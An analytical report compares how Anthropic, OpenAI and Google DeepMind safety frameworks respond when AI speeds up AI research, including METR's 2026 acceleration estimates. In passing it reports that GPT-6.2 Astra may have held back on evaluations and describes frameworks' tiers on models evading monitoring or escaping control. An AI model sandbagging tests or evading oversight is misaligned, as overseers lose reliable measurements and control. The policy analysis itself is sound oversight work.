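A new biological risk no longer triggers the 30-day rule. In April 2026, Anthropic applied the rule to significant new risks under any of its thresholds, including those for weapons, but by July it had narrowed the rule to misalignment and automated research. Anthropic must still analyse any publicly released model that is significantly more capable than those whose chemical and biological risks it has already covered. The narrower rule is reasonable insofar as outsiders can't use an internal model, but they might steal it. An internal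 model that became much better at biology but no better at AI research could go without a public analysis until the next Risk Report or the model's release.

Meeting the threshold doesn't make Risk Reports more frequent either. If the pace of progress doubles, 12 months of progress at the old rate will happen in the six months between reports, which is enough to reach the biological threshold in the earlier example.

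### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the policy commits Anthropic to following the industry recommendation in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has built a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will require a strong argument, along the recommended lines, that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

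Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for safety. It would delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

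These promises don't cover the most awkward case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that all its rivals are careful, so neither promise to delay applies. A delay in this case would also hurt Anthropic the most and do the least to slow the field.

The promises also depend on knowing what rivals are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Competitors keep much of their work on unreleased models secret. The appendix calls for "clear" or "strong" evidence about that work, so Anthropic has no obligation to delay when it is in doubt.

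If Anthropic had a clear lead, it would have to produce the full argument about state-backed teams and stolen weights even if its models scored poorly in biology. In that case, version 3.4 has a cross-domain trigger backed by a commitment.

Anthropic can do more than it has promised, and in April 2026 it added a reminder that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral.

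### How the threshold changed

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times since it first appeared in 2024.

| Version | What met the threshold | What Anthropic required or planned |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Protection of weights against most non-state thieves, and probably more; an argument about misaligned goals |
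| 2.1 and 2.2, 2025 | A lower level for replacing the entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatic acceleration | At the lower level, the 2024 requirements; at the higher one, protection against state-level thieves as well |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | The company's plan, with a separate recommendation for the industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacement of the whole research staff, or double the pace expected without AI | The same |
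| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but the pace must also be double the fastest seen before | The same |

Anthropic's concerns extended beyond AI research from the start. It introduced the threshold because automation could bring rapid and unpredictable advances, and it feared that new risks might emerge faster than it could evaluate and address them. Yet the safeguards it required covered only stolen weights and misaligned models. A company that met the 2024 threshold didn't have to strengthen its biology filters or produce an argument about weapons. The new recommendation is broader, but it is optional.

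The measure has changed too. In 2025, Anthropic looked at the growth of the world's most capable model, whoever had built it. Under Version 3.0, the threshold depended on what a single model could do, and under the April revision it depended on the pace of AI capabilities as a whole. The April change made the threshold more useful for other risk domains, where the pace of progress determines whether a safeguard is ready in time.

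Version 3.0 also removed an early warning by dropping the lower level, which was about replacing an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, 2026, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models so that it didn't have to rely on that judgement alone.

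Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to respond when AI could do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic had some reason to drop that threshold, because a level that nobody can assess reliably isn't much of a safeguard. But it didn't replace it with another early threshold, and wrote only that adding thresholds that come sooner or are easier to measure might be sensible. By the time AI can replace the entire research staff, much of the time to prepare biological safeguards may be gone.

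### The dispute over version 3.0

Before the rewrite, Anthropic described its central promise in absolute terms. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, it stated a core commitment not to train or deploy models without measures that keep risks acceptable.

The main argument for dropping that promise is that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic adds that careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

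The old promise also had an exception, in a footnote to the 2025 policy. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so created a serious risk for the world. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 is therefore less of a break with the past than the absolute wording of 2024 suggests. But it does reverse the default, because Anthropic now has to delay only if it has evidence about its rivals, whereas before it had to keep its safeguards unless a rival was reckless.

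Anthropic also argues for flexibility. Earlier versions of its policy promised specific controls for each level of danger, but the company came to think these were too rigid for abilities nobody has seen yet. It now prefers to require a strong argument without prescribing the controls. This is sensible for a threshold like automated research, where the right protection depends on what the resulting models can do. But Anthropic points out that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. It thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate, though until they do, Anthropic judges its own.

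GovAI cautiously supports the rewrite. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow, and it values the openness of the new reports and roadmaps. It objects that these documents still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI thinks whether the rewrite does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

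Amodei's argument that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top" makes the concern about other companies more serious. Amodei says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, those companies nearly always become more interested in it. If so, a firm promise from Anthropic would put pressure on its rivals, and dropping the promise would remove that pressure. It is hard to argue both that a company achieves nothing by holding back alone and that its example changes the industry.

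The pause in November supports both sides to some extent. Anthropic held back models though no rule forced it to, which suggests it didn't need the old promise to act. It also acted without waiting for its rivals, which it had said it couldn't commit to doing. But outsiders can rely less on a voluntary pause, because the company can end it at any time.

The collective-action argument is strongest for steps that would set a company back substantially. A company that stops work for six months may lose its place at the front while its rivals go on creating the same dangers. But promising to repeat its biological and cyber tests within 30 days of meeting the research threshold would delay Anthropic very little and give a careless rival almost no advantage. Version 3.4 contains no such promise, although Anthropic could add one to its own plan without waiting for anyone else.

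## What OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks ask for

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both take on duties when AI research is automated, but most of these duties concern securing the model's weights and keeping the model under human control. They change protection against weapons and cyberattacks only indirectly. OpenAI doesn't promise to repeat its biological and cyber tests when AI research speeds up, and Google DeepMind says only that it may repeat its own.

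### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers what it calls AI self-improvement, meaning an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including work that makes the system itself more capable. Until April 2025, this was part of a broader category, "Model Autonomy". OpenAI gave it a category of its own because AI capabilities might accelerate in a way that is hard to track and may be impossible to undo.

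A model reaches High when it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline.

A model reaches Critical when it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The "leading indicator" is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The "lagging indicator" is that the model causes "a generational model improvement" in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from o1 to o3, two of its earlier models, in four weeks.

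| Domain | Response at High | Response at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards; help improve public policy and pandemic preparedness |
| Cyberattack | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use; help improve cyber defence | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
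| AI self-improvement | Security controls | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |

OpenAI's framework lists the fewest safeguards for self-improvement. At the High threshold, it requires only security controls, so a model could transform research at OpenAI without triggering any new limit on how staff use it. This is odd, because a model that speeds up research is used inside the company. OpenAI does call for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but it ties them to the High threshold for cyberattack capability.

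OpenAI also keeps a second list of abilities that it studies but doesn't yet track with thresholds. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. As a potential response, OpenAI lists a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model at High or Critical in any tracked domain. If OpenAI applies this, a model that is High only in self-improvement would need the report too. The rule would cross domains, but it would require a check on the model's own behaviour, not new protection against weapons.

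OpenAI has a High level for self-improvement to give itself lead time. The Critical level will require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High. The same reasoning applies to a biological safeguard that takes nine months to build, though OpenAI doesn't extend it to biology. Anthropic dropped a similar early level in February 2026.

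The response at Critical is much stricter, because OpenAI must halt development. The table would let it resume once it had written a safeguards standard, but the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI would have to build them as well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet written a Critical standard for any domain in 2025. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra became Critical for cyberattack before it had done so. The same could happen with self-improvement, and development would then stay halted until OpenAI had written the standard and met it.

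Neither level of self-improvement changes what OpenAI must do about biology or cyberattack. A halt would still help with both, because a model that isn't developed further doesn't get better at either. In the earlier example, a company that stopped development today would finish the safeguard in month 9, still 12 months of progress short of the biological threshold. A halt is an untargeted precaution for every domain, and its value depends on how early it starts.

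Two general clauses in OpenAI's framework could also lead it to start work on biological safeguards earlier. OpenAI promises to start on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", without waiting for a formal finding. It also requires extra safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach Critical. If research doubles in speed and OpenAI's staff revise their biological forecasts to match, both clauses apply sooner. But the framework includes no instruction to revise those forecasts when self-improvement reaches High.

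### How late the Critical level would trigger

The online critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the lagging indicator lets about three years of progress build up before it triggers. That figure depends on how long "several months" is. Three years of progress at the 2024 pace would take 7.2 months at five times that pace (36 ÷ 5), so the critique's figure is at the high end unless it also counts progress made while the pace was rising to fivefold.

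Even three months is too long for the company in the earlier example, whose model would reach the biological threshold after 2.4 months at that pace.

A more moderate speed-up could do more harm, because it might never meet the lagging indicator. A company that ran at four times the 2024 pace for a year would make four years of progress without meeting it. Even at double pace, which is Anthropic's threshold, the safeguard in the example is three months late.

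The leading indicator might be met first, since OpenAI could conclude that it has a superhuman research agent while progress is only two or three times as fast as in 2024. But OpenAI would have to decide what counts as superhuman in a job that includes choosing problems, designing experiments and knowing when to give up on an idea.

The critique also argues that nobody can measure the lagging indicator, because OpenAI doesn't define a generation or give a way to compare one release with another. OpenAI's recent releases show the difficulty. It published safety reports on GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, at intervals of 8 weeks and nearly 11 weeks. OpenAI's own example of a fivefold speedup, to four weeks per generation, implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI was therefore moving at roughly twice its 2024 pace if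 each recent step was a full generation, but at about the same pace if the two steps together made one. Release dates are a crude guide, because a company works on several models at once, but the framework doesn't offer a better method.

The critique would replace the indicator with METR's "time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Development would halt when an independent body measured a horizon of more than two months. An outsider with access to the model could run such a test, which is an advantage over records of internal progress. It would be expensive, though, because someone would have to assemble tasks that take people two months and confirm how long they take. It would also measure one model's ability rather than the pace of progress, and the pace matters more for biology.

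### OpenAI's ratings in 2026

OpenAI reports its ratings in a system card, a safety report that accompanies a model's release.

| Model | Release | AI self-improvement | Cyberattack | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Below High | High | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Below High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Below High | Critical | High |
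| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For the November models, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at High for self-improvement that the company is releasing to outsiders. The wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier.

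OpenAI used five tests of self-improvement for GPT-6 Astra. The one closest to daily research work contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to 32 bugs, which was below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High. In another test, the model has one chip and must speed up the training of a small language model as much as possible. OpenAI warns that success on this test doesn't show that a model can design and run training at full scale. The other three tests cover writing efficient code for OpenAI's own hardware, improving an existing model in five hours, and solving 72 data-science problems drawn largely from public competitions.

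All five tests measure what one model can do on a set task. The High threshold is defined by an effect on the whole research staff, so OpenAI has to infer that effect from the scores. None of the tests measures the pace of progress, and the lagging indicator requires that measurement.

OpenAI's self-improvement tests also lack an outside examiner. The Astra card includes biological tests by SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, and cyber tests by Irregular, a security company, but its section on self-improvement reports only OpenAI's own results. The critique had made the same complaint about the GPT-5.5 card, in which self-improvement was the only tracked domain with no external evaluators. Confidentiality explains part of this, since the debugging test uses OpenAI's internal research. But METR reviewed unpublished evidence on the same subject for Anthropic, so a company can choose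 to let outsiders review such material. OpenAI's framework doesn't require outside testing for any domain, but provides for it when the company decides that a release warrants it and such testing is feasible.

When GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in November, the framework required only security controls. OpenAI already had strict ones because GPT-6 Astra had been rated Critical for cyberattack. It had monitored that model's internal use, encrypted its saved versions, tightened access to them, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. This makes it hard to tell which of the precautions for GPT-6.2 Astra came from the new rating. OpenAI describes them as a response to misuse by people and misaligned behaviour by models. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model is High and for stepping up its monitoring and alignment checks, but doubts that these measures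 would be enough in the cases that matter most.

OpenAI's biological ratings did not change when the others did. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the tests for High in biology and slightly higher overall on those for Critical. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had risen a level in cyberattack but not in biology. On a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell will assemble, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, both below OpenAI's threshold for concern of 0.600. On another test, which involves predicting how mutations affect a protein, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, still below the threshold of 0.60.

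This is some evidence against the premise that biology keeps up with AI research, but it covers only a few months. Mowshowitz also worries that GPT-6.2 Astra may have held back, because it showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. SecureBio saw clearer gains when it let GPT-6 Astra work as an agent. A version without the usual refusals reproduced published biological AI models at 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A cross-domain trigger is also mainly about later models, and these scores can't establish how those will perform.

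OpenAI has begun some work to prepare for biological risks without a trigger. By September it was developing four detailed scenarios for the Critical level in biology, and it had held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, who helped it identify the main bottlenecks for an attacker and extend its list of possible safeguards. A cross-domain trigger would call for this kind of work, but OpenAI can slow or stop it regardless of the pace of research.

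### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

The newer document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under the newer document, a risk is systemic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident.

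OpenAI's framework places self-improvement under loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It has no separate category for AI research. The loss-of-control category has three tiers. At the second, a model can handle long and complex tasks about as well as a human expert, and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping human control. None of the tiers depends on how fast research is moving, so a company could double its pace with models that are easy to monitor and stay below the second tier.

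The document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use in some cases where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. It would mostly not cover well-behaved models speeding up research inside the company.

One clause in OpenAI's framework could still serve as a cross-domain trigger. Under it, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A sharp rise in the pace of research would be a sensible condition to include. If OpenAI's case for its biological safeguards assumed that the next dangerous level was a year away, a doubling of pace would undermine that case, and the company would have to reassess it. OpenAI could include this condition without rewriting either framework, but the clause lets the company choose the conditions.

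OpenAI also commits to reporting safety incidents to the authorities where the law requires it, and to considering whether other outreach is advisable. But faster research isn't in itself an incident, and the Preparedness Framework doesn't require OpenAI to notify the government at either level of self-improvement.

### Google's acceleration and automation levels

Google has two critical levels for machine learning research, and it recommends more security for them than for any of its weapons or cyber levels.

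| Level | What meets it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration level 1 | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates | Level 3 |
| Automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |
| Critical levels for weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation | The model makes severe harm more likely through misuse | Level 2+ |

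The security levels follow the RAND scale. Google's "2+" starts from RAND's second level and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Level 3 may add measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights on their own and to prevent data from leaving the company. Level 4 may also isolate the weights and strengthen security at data centres.

Google's automation level is stricter than Anthropic's on cost. AI that did all the research staff's work at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's threshold, which allows up to five times, but not Google's. Google's acceleration level is vaguer, since it doesn't define how large a "substantial" acceleration is or which years set the historical rate. Under this rule, Google could treat a speed-up of one third as enough, which would suit the biological example well, or wait for a fivefold increase.

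The extra security reflects Google's concern that a thief could use a model at the automation level to develop abilities far beyond those in the other critical levels. The acceleration level gets weaker protection because a thief who took the weights without the workflows built around them would get less of the benefit.

Higher security is the part of Google's response that most clearly affects other risk domains. If Google finds that a model already at the critical level for biology also meets the acceleration level, the recommended security level rises from 2+ to 3. This makes the model harder to steal for a group that wants its help with a weapon. The filters on the public version don't change.

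Google doesn't bind itself to these levels. It may accept lower security if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar models no better. It may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It insists that the whole field must take on the burden of level 4. Anthropic makes much the same argument for separating its own plan from its industry recommendations.

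### A safety case before release and internal use

When a model reaches a critical level, Google requires a safety case, which it defines as an assessable argument that the associated severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. For weapons and cyberattack, Google requires the safety case before the model's release. For machine learning research, it also requires one before "high-risk internal deployments", such as using the model to automate machine learning research. Low-risk releases, such as those to a small group of trusted testers, may go ahead without the full process.

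The wording of the acceleration level makes this harder to apply. A model meets that level only after people have used it and progress has sped up, so the safety case can come before public release or another high-risk use, but not before the internal deployment that caused the acceleration. Google's alert thresholds are meant to give earlier notice, but to do so here they would have to draw on forecasts or early signs that research is speeding up.

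Google expects a safety case for AI research automation to cover how well the safeguards match the model's abilities, how the model tends to behave, and how serious any related incidents have been. The safeguards may include limits on what the model can do, monitoring, auditing, alignment training and measures against large-scale misuse. The safety case can therefore extend to weapons, but Google doesn't require separate evidence for each kind of weapon.

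A more promising link appears in Google's list of factors for judging the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Google says only that assessments "could" consider the likelihood and consequences of "capability improvements after the risk assessment", and it lists this factor for biological and cyber misuse as well as for AI research. If AI progress doubles in speed, a biological assessment would become outdated in half the time as new models are developed, so an assessor who took this factor seriously would want a wider safety margin.

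Google's framework is weak on insider misuse because its safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse apply to releases outside the company. For staff, Google considers ordinary controls such as background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now, and reaching an AI research capability level doesn't change that. Anthropic recommends that the industry provide an argument that covers even insiders with the most access.

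Google requires a safety case before a model at either research level is released or put to risky internal use. Further development can continue without one, as long as it meets the security condition, whereas OpenAI would stop development at its Critical level.

### Misalignment and the new tracked levels

In version 3.1, Google merged machine learning research with misalignment, which it had previously handled as a separate, exploratory area. This makes practical sense because a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to interfere with its own monitoring or with the training of its successors. OpenAI's document for regulators also places research automation next to the problem of keeping control of AI. Google continues to list misuse and structural risks among the dangers, so the domain still covers weapons.

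The same version introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which cover significant harm that falls short of severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes them as a way to begin a proportionate response before a model reaches a critical level. There is one for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for cyberattack. A model meets the weapons level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of an attack that does significant harm.

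The tracked level in the merged domain is about stealth. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk internal use. If Google finds the internal risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

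The tracked level for biology could help with the timing problem, because it prompts work on safeguards before models can do the worst damage. There is no tracked level for research acceleration alone, so a model with little ability to act stealthily could speed up Google's research considerably without triggering one. Google would then have to rely on the alert threshold for acceleration, which it sets only "marginally earlier" than the critical level.

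Google DeepMind publishes its models' results against these levels in safety reports. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates from November, five months before the merger, and still describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory. It doesn't include later Gemini models' results on the combined domain or the new tracked levels.

### When Google would tell a government

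Google aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The information may include the model's relevant characteristics, the test results and Google's plans to reduce the risk. This aim applies to the critical levels for AI research as well as those for weapons and cyberattack.

The word "unmitigated" narrows Google's commitment considerably. If a model doubled the pace of Google's research but Google judged its own safeguards adequate, the condition wouldn't be met. A government might still want to know about the doubling, for example to estimate how soon to expect stronger models from Google and its competitors. Google also limits the commitment to cases where sharing would make frontier AI safer, and it may withhold proprietary or sensitive information.

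### The three companies compared

The table shows what each company's framework attaches to its own threshold for AI research automation.

| Response | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent biological and cyber tests | Absent | Absent | Conditional: Google may test more often if progress erodes its safety buffer |
| Stronger safeguards | Recommended for the industry, against catastrophic harm of every kind | Required: security controls at High, a halt at Critical | Recommended: security level 3 or 4. Required: safeguards before release and high-risk internal use |
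| Affirmative safety case | Recommended for the industry; required of Anthropic if it has a clear lead | Required in a limited form, as a Safeguards Report | Required before release and high-risk internal use |
| Notice to governments | Required as public disclosure, in Risk Reports | Conditional: safety incidents that the law makes reportable | Conditional: an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

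When a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI compiles an internal Safeguards Report, which is close to a safety case for a single domain. It covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. For High in self-improvement, the report could be quite narrow because the framework requires only security controls.

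OpenAI has the strongest response but the latest trigger. It is the only one of the three companies that would have to halt development at a research threshold regardless of its lead over competitors, but its clearest measure of pace is a fivefold acceleration over several months. Google's term "substantially" is so vague that the company could act much earlier, but outsiders couldn't easily show that it had acted too late. Anthropic sets a specific figure between the two and has the broadest response, though it only recommends most of it.

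All three frameworks also allow the company to respond to competitors with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements in a domain if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It would have to publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than that developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google may take other companies' security and safeguards into account without having to meet a similar list of conditions.

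For biology, the differences are clearest in the earlier example, where the pace has doubled and the safeguard will be three months late. Under Anthropic's recommendation, someone would have to examine the biological evidence now, but Anthropic has promised to follow the recommendation only in certain circumstances.

A doubling wouldn't meet OpenAI's lagging indicator. Its models might well have reached the High capability level, in which case OpenAI would have to protect their weights. It would start work on the biological safeguard early only if its staff had updated their forecast for biology.

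Google would probably have to decide whether a doubling counts as substantial. If it does, the weights should get level 3 security, and the model needs a safety case before release or further high-risk internal use. Google may also bring its biological tests forward. A test in month 3 would show the model halfway to the threshold and only three months from reaching it, with six months of work on the safeguard remaining. Google would then know in time to hold the model back, but it would have needed to speed up work on the safeguard when the pace first changed.

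## Anthropic's November 2026 finding that it had met its threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. In August it had put the acceleration at less than double, though the measured pace was already close to double. Much of the change therefore came from how Anthropic described its evidence and from forecasts it has not published.

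### The August estimate

Anthropic's August 14 Risk Report disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company didn't plan to release the model but wasn't slowing development in general. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

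In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

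The public wording was accurate but much less precise than what Anthropic knew. "Less than double" could mean 1.2, in which case the biological safeguard in the earlier example would be ready a month early. At 1.97, the safeguard is almost three months late, and the model reaches the biological threshold only about three days later than it would at exactly double. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

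METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The cause of the speed-up was also uncertain. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused it in 2025, but believed its models were a key reason the faster trend had continued.

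METR (2026) had raised a related objection in its May review of the previous Risk Report, from February. It said Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Anthropic had also relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the report.

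### How METR measured the pace

On November 5, METR published a second, much broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR researchers worked on it between August 12 and October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

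The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR's main result was that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. A rate of 10 points a year, for example, would have become 19.

METR could include models that Anthropic never released, dating each by when it became available to most employees. Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models make a lasting change in that rate more plausible. By Mowshowitz's account, the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

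The table's last column applies each estimate to the earlier example, in which the biological threshold is 12 months of ordinary progress away and the safeguard is ready in month 9. It assumes that biological ability rises as fast as the overall score.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Model reaches the biological threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | Month 6.1 |
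| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | Month 6.3 |
| AECI, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | Month 8 to month 4.3 |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | Month 10.9 to month 4.1 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 | Month 8.6 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | Month 6 |

METR was unsure of its overall judgement and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. If the figure were 3, the safeguard in the example would be five months late.

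The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Combining benchmarks into an index also requires an assumption about how far apart tasks are in difficulty. If the hard tasks are closer together than assumed, recent gains look larger than they are. Different assumptions produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

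The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the claim of a doubling. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence it couldn't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

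### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. That doesn't answer Tadepalli's objection, which concerns the total computing power available for research. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The gap between 12 and 2 also shows that a researcher's sense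 of speed is a poor measure of the company's progress.

AI's share of the increase affects whether a pace of 2 meets the threshold. Anthropic's policy compares the actual pace with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The threshold is double the baseline, so it is 2.4 if the baseline includes the extra hiring and other non-AI changes, and 2 if the baseline is the old trend.

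The policy requires only that AI could account for a substantial part of the doubling, which fits the old trend better. But on the stricter reading, METR's central estimate falls short of the threshold, and Anthropic could have met it only by forecasting further acceleration.

The policy also requires that even greater acceleration seem likely if the trend continues. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

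### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the redactions as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR didn't endorse this reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

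Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its policy, defended the redactions. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

This is a good reason to withhold a training method, because publishing a technique that doubles the pace of progress would give rivals the same speedup, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a summary figure. Anthropic could have written "just below two" in August without revealing how it reached that pace.

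METR's independence had other limits. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

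### Three filings in fifteen days

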